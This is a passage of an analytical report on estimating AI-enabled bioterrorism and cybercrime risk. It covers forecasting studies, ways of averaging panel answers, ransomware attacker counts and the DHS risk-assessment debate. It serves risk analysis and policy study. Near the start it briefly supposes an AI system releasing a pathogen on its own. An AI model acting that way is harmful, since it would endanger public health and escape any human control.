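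But the groups gave fairly similar answers to narrower questions about laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular causes. Alternatively, the experts may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

Forecasts in the tournament also depended on which past events forecasters counted. They disagreed about whether a historical rate should include only successful uses of biological weapons, or also attempts, suspected uses and cases in which someone would have used such a weapon had it been available. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, which gave a rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons. Most of the tournament's questions concern the distant future, so it does not yet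 show which group is more accurate.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

A laboratory trial gives a much quicker test. Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, ran the 153-participant trial that CSIS describes. The participants, all novices, had eight weeks to attempt three core laboratory tasks. Some could use the internet and AI chatbots, and the others only the internet. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

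| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The virologists may have found it hard to imagine how a beginner would struggle with tasks that virologists do routinely. But the samples were small, and none of the reported differences between the groups was statistically significant. The superforecasters also wrongly expected AI to double the success rate.

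Forecasters in the earlier FRI study had instead underestimated AI. The median participant expected AI to match the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that models had done so by the time they published. The two studies suggest that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

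Judging by the first panel's conditional forecasts, forecasters who knew that AI had passed the virology test should have put the epidemic risk at around 1.5%. The forecasters in the Active Site study began work after FRI had published that result, yet their median for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline. They were a different group and answered a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Still, when a hypothetical finding comes true, people seem to change their minds less than they said they would.

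The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately still disagreed widely about the outbreak risk. Their median estimate was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers spanned a factor of more than 70. After learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

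Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a future trial with newer AI would change forecasts of the outbreak risk. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in success rates little more than doubled the forecast risk. If half of novices succeeded, the median forecast rose to 1.3%.

These answers make sense if novices account for only part of the risk. Suppose that skilled attackers, states and accidents account for 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% baseline, and that the remaining 0.1, about a third, comes from novices and rises in proportion to their success. A fivefold improvement in novices' success would then give 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7%, which is the panel's median, and a tenfold improvement would give 1.2%, close to the panel's 1.3%. Righetti's model has a similar split, with people without a biology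 PhD accounting for about a quarter of the baseline risk. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers can be explained without assuming that the number of attempts rises with skill.

A good forecast of the trial is evidence that someone understands how hard the laboratory work is. It is little evidence of how well they can judge how many people want to cause an epidemic, and no comparable experiment can test that judgement.

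### Why tiny probabilities are hard to estimate

Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, so Righetti gave the reviewers a list of familiar comparisons. About 1 in 60,000 Americans is a neurosurgeon, and about 1 in 600,000 is an elected federal politician. The chance of being struck by lightning in a year is about 1 in a million. Without such a scale, people can easily give an answer that sounds small but isn't. Two participants in the FRI survey gave answers that implied an intent rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if that rate applied only to biology PhDs, it would mean 150 attempts a year.

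Percentages make such mistakes more likely. One in 10 million is 0.00001%, and a person who leaves out two zeros raises the estimate a hundredfold. Someone may also choose 0.1% because it feels like the smallest sensible answer. These errors don't cancel out in an average, because an answer can be far too high but never below zero.

Breaking the question into steps can instead make the final estimate too low. People who estimate a long chain of probabilities often make each one too moderate, or forget that someone who has passed one step is more likely to pass the next. Righetti warned the reviewers about this problem, which some forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. One reviewer said that multiplying so many estimates seemed likely to compound any errors, and that it was easy to lose track of one's own view.

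Forecasters usually improve by finding out whether they were right, but rare events give them almost no feedback. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 0.03%. The first would expect ten years without an epidemic with a probability of about 97%, and the second with 99.7%, so such a decade would barely favour the lower estimate. It would take about 400 years without an epidemic to favour it by a factor of three. FRI says in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that it has more work coming on methods for improving low-probability forecasts.

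### Median, arithmetic mean or geometric mean?

Modelers also have to combine a panel's answers into a single number, and for rare events the choice of method can matter more than the choice of panel. Suppose five forecasters estimate the intent rate among 20 million people as 1 in 1 billion, 1 in 100 million, 1 in 10 million, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000. Their answers imply 0.02, 0.2, 2, 20 and 20,000 attempts a year.

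| Method | Attempts a year, all five forecasters | Attempts a year without the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 1.1 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4,004 | 5.6 |

The median is the middle answer. It is hard to distort, which is useful when some people have misread the question, but it does not reflect how high the highest answers are. If the fourth forecaster had said 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1 million, the median would still be two attempts a year.

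The geometric mean averages the answers on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. This is reasonable if the forecasters are all roughly estimating the same quantity and are equally likely to err in either direction. However, a single answer of zero makes the mean zero.

If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean of their answers gives the expected number of attempts. But a single mistake can change the mean enormously. In the example, one person's answer accounts for almost all of it.

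The choice of average matters much less for larger probabilities. In the Lugar survey, the average five-year estimate for a radiological attack was 27.1% and the median was 25%. But the choice does matter for the small probabilities in the Active Site study's outbreak forecasts. If three forecasters gave that study's lower quartile, median and upper quartile (0.005%, 0.3% and 1%), the geometric mean of their estimates would be 0.11%, the median 0.3% and the arithmetic mean 0.44%. FRI reports medians, so its headline figures would not change if the quarter of its forecasters with the highest estimates raised them tenfold.

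The person who gave an extreme answer can often say whether it was a slip or a considered minority view, which no formula can determine. Righetti pointed out clear errors and inconsistencies in the reviewers' answers and let the reviewers decide whether to revise their answers. If a forecaster still says 1 in 1,000 after learning that this means 150 attempts a year by biology PhDs alone, a modeller has more reason to include that answer in an arithmetic mean.

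## How are attackers counted in models of AI-enabled cybercrime?

Modellers have far more data on cybercrime than on bioterrorism. Attacks happen every day, so a modeller can base estimates on existing criminals instead of guessing how many people would try something unprecedented. Most of these criminals want money, so their earnings provide a rough check on the model. Victims, insurers and police also record some of the losses.

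These records are far from complete, however. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with a 2026 estimate of about $500 billion a year in damage, which has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The second figure is larger partly because it covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. Criminals also rarely reveal how many of them there are or how often they fail, so modellers have to infer the number of attackers from indirect evidence.

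### Nine models and five levels of attacker

Murray and colleagues built nine cyber models, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. They describe attackers using an operational capacity (OC) scale, from OC1 to OC5, developed by the US research organisation RAND. The scale classifies operations rather than people, so an "OC3 actor" is one whose operations reach OC3 at most.

| Level | Typical attacker | Scenarios modelled |
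|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | Invoice fraud through phishing |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion; selling stolen logins |
| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading websites; ransomware against smaller firms; ransomware against large firms |
| OC4 | A leading state cyber unit | Sabotage of a smaller power utility; sabotage of a large one |
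| OC5 | A top state's highest-priority operation | Espionage against a defence contractor |

The six scenarios at the first three levels are mainly about money. The other three involve states, so they can't be checked against criminals' incomes.

For each model, Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline risk, the risk with the best AI of October 2025, and the risk with a hypothetical AI that can do nearly all the tasks in two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. AI has since reached that level on Cybench, where *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports a top score of about 93% by July 2026.

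### What does "10 actors" mean?

The report's worked example is ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The targets are firms with 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in revenue. Before any help from AI, the expected damage is:

10 actors × 200 attempts each × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This amounts to 2,000 attempts and 128 successes. Each success costs about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is $550,000.

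An actor here is a gang of about ten people. Most such gangs are affiliates, which carry out attacks using software and services from a larger criminal operator and give it a share of the ransom. Murray and colleagues assume that the three largest operators have 150 affiliates each and that five others have 50 each, for a total of 700. The figure of 150 is loosely based on the operator LockBit, which had 193 affiliates at its peak. They then narrow these 700 gangs to the ones that fit the scenario.

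| Gangs that remain | Share kept | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | | 700 |
| Those with about ten members | About a third, rounded down | 200 |
| Those that target firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Those that both steal and lock data | 40% | 32 |
| Those that break in through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

The other 500 affiliates have one or two people each, which brings the total to about 3,000 people. The "10 actors" are made up of about 100 of those people.

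The last three shares come mostly from statistics about attacks, not attackers. If 29% of attacks begin with a software flaw, all 200 gangs might use this method some of the time, rather than 29% of them using only this method and the rest never using it. If each gang made 200 attempts a year and 4.6% of these (40% × 40% × 29%) fitted the scenario, they would make about 1,900 relevant attempts, nearly the same as in the model. The figure of 10 is therefore better understood as the equivalent of ten gangs working full time on one kind of attack. It could double without any new criminals if existing gangs switched to this kind of attack.

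Murray and colleagues give a 90% interval of 1 to 40 actors. They get the bottom of the range by multiplying low values for the first three shares and the top by multiplying high values, which tends to make an interval too wide. But they use the same starting figure of 700 and the same software-flaw share (32%) at both ends, which tends to make it too narrow. They estimate that about 80 operators exist but count the affiliates of only eight. If the other 72 had five affiliates each, the total would rise by 360, or about half. But some affiliates may work for several operators, and adding up the operators' lists would count them more than once.

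### How many attacks does each gang attempt?

The figure of 200 attempts per gang depends on what counts as an attempt. In this model, an attempt starts when a gang tries to break into a particular firm, and searching the internet for possible victims doesn't count. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If 3,000 people had made them, each would have made more than 160,000 in a year, so the 493 million must be a count of something much smaller.

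Murray and colleagues use three methods to estimate how many attacks a gang attempts each year. The gang's working time would allow about 150, past successes suggest 350, and collecting one ransom a month would require 400. They choose 200, with an interval of 75 to 500, because they trust the working-time method most.

The estimate of 350 attempts per gang assumes that each person succeeds three or four times a year and that 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, the same method would give about 550 attempts, which is above the top of the interval.

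A more serious problem is that some of the evidence counts successes per affiliate, while the calculation treats them as successes per person. LockBit's roughly 190 affiliates attacked more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three each per year. Some of those affiliates were probably gangs. Dividing 3,000 people by 700 affiliates gives an average of 4.3 people per affiliate. At LockBit's rate, a gang of ten would therefore have about eight successes a year, compared with 12.8 in the model (200 × 0.064). The final figure of 200 attempts is thus fairly consistent with LockBit's record, although the method that produced 350 was flawed.

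### Do the incomes and ransoms add up?

Murray and colleagues first check whether the criminals' incomes look realistic. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member. After the operator's share and other costs, they estimate that each member would keep about $150,000. This is several times the $30,000 salary they assume for a Russian cybersecurity professional, but less than the yearly takings of one LockBit affiliate, who extorted $1.9 million over three years. These incomes are plausible, but they can't be used to check the number of gangs, because each member would earn the same whether there were ten gangs or a thousand.

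The second check compares the model with ransom payments worldwide. The ten gangs collect about $20 million a year. If all 3,000 affiliate members earned as much per person as the 100 people in these gangs, the total would be about $600 million, fairly close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis recorded for 2024. The number of gangs cancels out here too, because the calculation multiplies 3,000 people by the average takings per person. The check supports that product, but 1,500 people earning twice as much would fit equally well. Neither check tests the step from 700 affiliates to ten actors.

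As a third check, other figures in the appendix imply 1.28 successes per person per year, or about 3,800 for 3,000 people. According to one 2025 source, ransomware groups claimed roughly 600 to 800 attacks a month, or 7,200 to 9,600 a year. This suggests there are more attackers than the model assumes, or each one succeeds more often. However, gangs may invent some claims, and some attacks involve only stolen data. The two totals still agree within a factor of two or three, which is a much better check than any available for Righetti's model of deliberate epidemics, since no such attack has ever happened.

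### The expert panel

To estimate how AI would change these figures, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked only on the model of ransomware against smaller firms. They estimated ten inputs at five levels of AI capability, discussed their estimates in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then estimated the inputs again.

The experts disagreed about whether AI would bring in new gangs. Some thought the main barrier was getting accepted by an operator, which AI doesn't remove. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without an operator, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. But an unknown gang might struggle to collect ransoms, because victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they recognise the gang's name. Some also pointed out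 that more of the 200 existing gangs could move into this kind of attack.

There was a similar disagreement about the number of attempts per gang. AI could speed up the most time-consuming technical work, but a gang might choose not to attack more often, to avoid attention.

Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because quantities have no upper limit. A step's 60% chance of success can rise by two thirds at most, whereas ten gangs could become 20 or 1,000. The closer agreement on probabilities therefore doesn't show that the experts understood them better.

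Some answers were also questionable. One expert estimated that an input with AI would be a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for an input at every level of AI capability. With only nine experts, one such answer can noticeably affect the result.

### Simulated experts

Nine busy experts couldn't provide the thousands of estimates that all the models needed, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

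For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. For example, if human experts expected AI to raise the number of gangs from a baseline of ten to 30, an estimate 70% lower would be nine, which is below the baseline. As a result, the human experts' estimated increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'.

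The simulated experts' answers also varied less and expressed less uncertainty, even though the prompt, which Murray and colleagues publish in their methodology, told the language model that it had been overconfident in the past. The answers may have been similar because the same model generated them for all five experts.

These differences matter because all the AI estimates for the other eight scenarios come from simulated experts. If the simulated experts underestimate quantities there too, the results will understate how many attackers AI adds. There is no record of the true values, so the comparison can't show whether the humans or the language model were more accurate.

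### How much does the number of actors matter?

Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total risk changes once the value of one factor is known. All four factors contributed to the uncertainty in total risk to a similar degree, so the number of actors did not account for most of it, despite the experts' disagreement about quantities.

The simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware model help to explain why.

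| Factor, with the best AI of October 2025 | 90% interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.44% to 15% | 34 |
| Number of actors | 3.7 to 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per actor | 71 to 588 | 8 |
| Recovery cost per success | $280,000 to $1.8 million | 7 |

The chance of success has the widest interval, even though no single probability can exceed 100%. An attack has to get through nine steps, and the uncertainty about each one adds to the total. The number of actors has the second-widest interval. Human experts might have given a wider one, since their estimates varied more on quantities.

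The 90% interval for total yearly damage runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200, compared with a factor of 240 for Righetti's baseline interval for deaths from epidemics. Although cyberattacks are frequent and their losses are partly recorded, this cyber model is therefore not much more precise than Righetti's, at least once it includes AI.

### Volume uplift

Volume uplift is the number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it, so it doesn't separate new attackers from more frequent attacks by existing ones. It would be two if ten gangs became twenty, or if the same ten gangs each attacked twice as often.

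In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' most likely values with the AI of October 2025 are 12 actors and 215 attempts each. That makes about 2,600 attempts, 1.3 times the baseline of 2,000. With the hypothetical AI that does nearly all the test tasks, the values are about 18 actors and 250 attempts each, or 4,400 attempts in total, 2.2 times the baseline. In both cases the number of actors grows by a larger proportion than the attempts per actor. The report's charts use averages instead of most likely values, so their figures differ somewhat.

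Volume uplift was largest for phishing and data theft, the work of amateurs and very small groups. It fell below one for OC5 espionage with October 2025 AI. The simulated experts' explanations suggested that AI tools could hinder a highly skilled team. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall was an artefact, because the simulated experts often failed to reproduce the long upper tail of the baseline intervals. This lowered the average even when the central estimate hardly changed.

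They also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in total risk. Because the model multiplies its factors, they compared the logarithms of the increases. For example, if AI doubled the number of actors and raised attempts per actor by 41%, the increase in actors would account for two thirds of the change and the increase in attempts for one third, because two successive 41% increases roughly double a number.

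No factor was the largest contributor in all nine scenarios. The number of actors, the chance of success and the damage per attack each mattered a great deal in some models and little in others. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' explanations included the risk of police detection and the cost of extra infrastructure, both of which limit how much more an existing group can do.

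The scenarios are also separate, so they don't show where additional actors come from. A gang that switched from attacking large firms to small ones would be a new actor in the small-firm model but might still be counted in the large-firm model. Adding up the actors across all nine models could therefore count the same people twice.

### Counting attacks instead of attackers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sorts attackers into five tiers, AT1 to AT5, from low-skilled criminals to states, instead of counting them. The tiers resemble RAND's levels, but the two are not interchangeable, because RAND designed its scale for attackers trying to steal AI models and these tiers describe people using AI against other victims. The paper's table of baseline harm puts ransomware against smaller firms in AT2, while Murray and colleagues put it at OC3 on RAND's scale.

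The paper starts from the number of attempts a year instead. The next table adds up its figures for each tier.

| Tier | Baseline attempts a year | Baseline harm | Extra attempts with AI | Extra harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 100 million | $120 billion | 19 million | $26 billion |
| AT2 | 2.5 million | $140 billion | 350,000 | $23 billion |
| AT3 | 75,000 | $150 billion | 7,500 | $18 billion |
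| AT4 | 3,200 | $60 billion | 160 | $0.2 billion |
| AT5 | 72 | $30 billion | 1 or 2 | $0.01 billion |

The AI in this calculation is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with public access. The paper sets the numbers of attempts, success rates and costs so that the baseline harm adds up to $500 billion, so the attempts are not observed counts. It describes the figures as illustrative and warns that if one row changes, another has to change to keep the total the same.

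The paper's figures for ransomware against smaller firms differ widely from other evidence. The paper assumes 500,000 attempts a year with a 20% success rate, or 100,000 successful attacks, which is more than ten times the number that all ransomware groups claimed in 2025. Many victims never appear in public lists, but the gap is large. If each ten-person gang made 200 attempts, as in the model by Murray and colleagues, 500,000 attempts would require 2,500 gangs, or 25,000 people. That model assumes only about 3,000 people in total.

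Nearly all the extra harm in the table also depends on extra attempts. The paper applies AI's higher success rates only to these new attempts, not to existing ones. In the row for ransomware against large organisations, AI adds 5,000 attempts and $12 billion of harm. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, it would add another $20 billion.

Counting attempts rather than people does have one advantage, because the number of people may become less informative as AI systems do more of the work. According to the paper, if AI can run attacks on its own at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on the AI's capabilities rather than the number of people using it. A model that counted people would then need a very different figure for attempts per person.

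### Has AI brought new people into cybercrime?

The ransomware figures for 2026 don't show an obvious jump in attacks. The security company NCC Group counted 749 incidents worldwide in May, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (2026). This is within the range of 600 to 800 a month that Murray and colleagues quote from 2025, although security companies count incidents in different ways. The total could also stay steady while new gangs replace old ones.

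Many attackers now appear to use AI. The share reported in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* could be high because established gangs have adopted AI or because newcomers depend on it. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits. That shows a lot of interest, but not how many people use the toolkits, since one person can write thousands of messages and many people who discuss a tool never use it.

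Established groups may still matter, since two groups accounted for a third of ransomware attacks in the UK (Woollacott, 2026, *The biggest change in ransomware is not simply that attacks are becoming*). But a group's name can cover many affiliates, so newcomers could be working under an old name. Existing attackers can also appear under new names. The number of active ransomware groups rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, but police disrupted LockBit in early 2024, and some of the new groups may have been made up of its former affiliates.

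People in the security industry expect AI to have a larger effect. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official who now works for an anti-ransomware company, warned that ransomware was becoming readily available on the dark web (Allison, *The ‘year of AI’*). Easier access would make it simpler for newcomers to start. Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI expects ransomware techniques to change significantly in the next year (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*). Both work for companies that sell protection, and neither prediction includes a count of attackers.

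Criminals' own records would be better evidence. A leak from LockBit showed that 75 affiliates had used its system and that about 110 attacks took place in the first four months of 2025, an annual rate of four or five per affiliate. Similar records from 2026 could show whether the number of affiliates had grown or each one was attacking more often.

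## Does the number of attackers stay the same when AI makes attacks easier?

Existing criminals have an obvious reason to attack more often if AI makes crime more profitable. It is less clear whether more people would try to cause an epidemic just because it had become easier. If AI made each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, the risk would rise tenfold with the same number of attempts, but fiftyfold with five times as many.

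Righetti expects the number of attackers to rise, and doubles the intent rate in the main AI scenario for everyone without a biology PhD. Someone who expects a weapon to take three months, with a 20% chance of success, seems more likely to try than someone who expects it to take a year, with a 1% chance. The average work per success is 15 months in the first case and 1,200 months in the second. The doubling is a guess, though, and Righetti suggests that future models could formally link intent to success.

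The model's inputs imply two very different relationships between people's chance of success and their likelihood of trying. At baseline, biology PhDs are 20 times as likely as STEM graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. With AI, STEM graduates become 11 times as likely to succeed as before, but only twice as likely to try. If their likelihood of trying rose as steeply with success as it does from STEM graduates to biology PhDs at baseline, it would increase about sixfold. The hand calculation would then give a 2.6% yearly chance of an epidemic with AI, instead of 1.14%.

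The better link depends on why PhDs attempt attacks at a higher rate. If they do so because they expect to succeed, AI gives other people the same reason to try. If they do so only because their work makes them more aware of biological weapons, a higher chance of success might have little effect on how often other people try.

### Why more people might try

AI may make people less likely to give up, but this increases the number of attempts only if they would otherwise have stopped before one month, the model's threshold for counting an attempt. Suppose 100 people start a project each year and 20 last a month. If a chatbot's quick answers keep 40 going that long, attempts double, although no more people want to cause an epidemic. The extra 20 are probably less persistent than the original 20, so the average success rate may fall. But helping someone continue from six months to a year raises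 the success rate, not the number of attempts.

Some attackers may also switch from conventional to biological weapons. The Global Terrorism Database records an average of about 4,000 attacks a year, fewer than one of them biological. Most of those attackers would have no use for an epidemic, but if one in 1,000 attacks became a biological attempt instead, there would be four more attempts a year, possibly more than are made today.

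AI might also give people the idea of causing mass harm, or a motive for it. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue in the 2026 CSIS brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that chatbots could act as mentors who validate grievances and encourage commitment. *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article from the Singapore research institute RSIS, describes how AI translation, media generation and chatbots may help extremists reach new people. In a report summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026), Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that research on misuse covers only one part of how AI relates to political violence. AI could itself create grievances, although someone angry about AI would not necessarily want to cause an epidemic.

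Finally, a publicised attack could inspire others. The hypothetical attack from the first section had 0.1 attempts a year and a 20% chance of success. If each success inspires two more attempts, every attempt leads to an average of 0.4 more, each of those leads to another 0.4, and so on. The total is 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17 attempts a year, of which about 0.033 succeed.

If AI doubles the chance of success to 40%, each attempt leads to 0.8 more on average. The total rises to 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 attempts a year, of which 0.2 succeed. Doubling the chance of success therefore increases the number of successes sixfold. Nobody knows how many people a deliberate epidemic would inspire, and a crackdown after the first one could make later attempts harder.

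### Why the number might barely change

Terrorists usually prefer methods they know will work. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A weapon that fails wastes scarce time and money, and long experiments give the authorities more chances to notice. Simple methods can also kill more people than sophisticated ones. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, while a gunman with no scientific expertise killed 49 at an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

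AI could reduce some of these difficulties by helping attackers avoid mistakes, but it wouldn't stop neighbours from noticing a laboratory. It could also make conventional attacks easier. If AI made bombings and biological attacks easier by the same amount, someone choosing between them would have no new reason to switch.

Making the weapon easier to build also doesn't remove the risk that it will infect a group's own supporters. But CSIS treats cults and nihilistic individuals as a greater danger. The FBI now uses the category "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who act mainly out of hatred for society and want it to collapse. Many of them want mass casualties and have no supporters to protect.

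The argument that intent stays stable is therefore stronger for organisations, which Righetti's model excludes, than for lone actors. Difficulty and the risk of arrest may be the main things stopping a lone actor who already wants mass death, and AI could reduce the difficulty.

### The dispute over attackers who adapt

Risk analysts argued about a similar problem after the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. DHS asked dozens of experts to estimate the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen. It then combined these estimates with models of the harm and ranked 28 pathogens by risk.

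In the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a scientific committee found that DHS's assessment contained mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated models and more detail than the data could support. Five committee members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues, also object in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or reactor failures. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists might respond to stronger defenses in one city by attacking another.

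In a hypothetical example, ten attackers a year choose between two routes, and at first all of them choose route A because it is more likely to succeed.

| Situation | Chance of success, route A | Chance of success, route B | Successes if everyone stays on A | Successes if everyone takes the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| A safeguard blocks most attacks on route A | 10% | 20% | 1 | 2 |
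| AI helps with route B instead | 40% | 50% | 4 | 5 |

A model that holds attackers' choices fixed predicts that the safeguard will prevent three successful attacks, but the safeguard prevents only two because the attackers switch to route B. If an attack by route B killed three times as many people as one by the original route, the safeguard would increase the death toll by half. The model also predicts that AI help with route B will have no effect, because nobody used that route before.

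Parnell and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that multiplying many small probabilities makes serious threats look insignificant, and that the DHS method would have dismissed the attacks of 11 September 2001. If an attacker is certain to attack and chooses at random between ten targets and ten weapons, each combination has a 1% chance, but the chances of all 100 combinations still add up to 100%. The total is too low only if the analyst leaves out some possible plots or underestimates their chances.

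The committee proposed models that calculate which attack would best serve the terrorists' aims, instead of asking experts how likely each attack is. In one model, the defender spends money on protection, the attacker sees this and responds, and the defender then limits the damage.

Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended probabilistic analysis as one tool among several. They considered expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and argued that all probabilities, whether they concern terrorists or natural disasters, depend on what the analyst currently knows.

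Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, and Louis Anthony Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that attackers act on what they themselves know. They give the example of an analyst who publishes a ranking of five attacks from most to least likely. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem likely to fail, only the third remains, and publishing the ranking has made it wrong.

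In another of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and will try A if it won't, defending against both plans is better than defending only against B, even though B is more likely to succeed. Defending against both saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B.

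If the attacker can research both plans, there is a 28% chance that both turn out to be hopeless and no attack takes place. An attempt is therefore less likely than in any other case in the example, and Brown and Cox call this the lowest risk. But the chance of a successful attack, before any defence, is 72%, compared with 60% if the attacker can do no research and simply tries B. Accurate advice from an AI system could similarly reduce the number of attempts without reducing the risk, by discouraging people with hopeless plans while helping others to choose better ones.

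Ezell responded that Brown and Cox had only "repackaged" limitations his team had already identified. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that he had refuted none of their examples. They added that asking analysts to consider what terrorists know "may be worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

Their objection is a strong reason not to use one fixed attack rate when comparing policies that change attackers' options, but a weaker reason to avoid probabilities altogether, because a modeller can estimate a new rate for each policy. Calculating the attacker's best choice also requires knowing what the attacker wants and believes, and many terrorists are poor strategists. Righetti's separate intent rates with and without AI roughly allow for adaptation, though they don't show whether the extra attackers are new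 or have switched from other weapons.

### Are skilled people more likely to try?

Righetti bases the tenfold gap in intent between biology PhDs and STEM graduates on reasoning about awareness and the chance of success, and on the example of Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher suspected of sending the 2001 letters. His case suggests that a professional scientist with legitimate access to dangerous material may misuse it.

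The over-representation of skilled attackers among known attacks doesn't show that expertise makes people more likely to try, because skilled attackers are more likely to succeed. If the two classes had equal intent rates, biology PhDs would make only about one in 130 of their combined attempts but account for one in eight of the laboratory successes.

Ivins is also a single case. If there had been 150,000 biology PhDs for 30 years, one case would give a rate of 0.22 per million PhDs a year, close to Righetti's 0.3, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.006 to 1.2. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the attack was not an attempt to start an epidemic.

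If skill and intent are linked, multiplying the average attempt rate by the average chance of success can give a badly wrong result. Suppose 20 million people make two attempts a year between them. One percent of these people are highly able and have a 50% chance of success, while the rest have a 0.5% chance. The average chance is about 1%, so two attempts would give 0.02 successes a year. This is correct only if the able people are no more or less likely to try than the rest. The last two columns show what happens if AI raises the less able group's chance to 10%.

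| Intent rate of able people, compared with the rest | Successes a year without AI | Successes a year with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.011 | 0.20 | 18 times |
| The same | 0.020 | 0.21 | 10 times |
| Ten times | 0.10 | 0.27 | 2.7 times |

The number of attempts is two a year in every row. If able people are ten times as likely to try as others, the risk without AI is five times higher than the product of the averages. This link between ability and trying matters much less with AI, because success then depends less on ability. A modeller who ignores a positive link will therefore underestimate the risk without AI and overestimate how many times AI multiplies it.

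Dividing people into classes, as Righetti does, captures the link between intent and success across classes but not within them. The average product of intent and success equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together.

Success rates from past attacks can mislead for a related reason. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented data on two kinds of attack.

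| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

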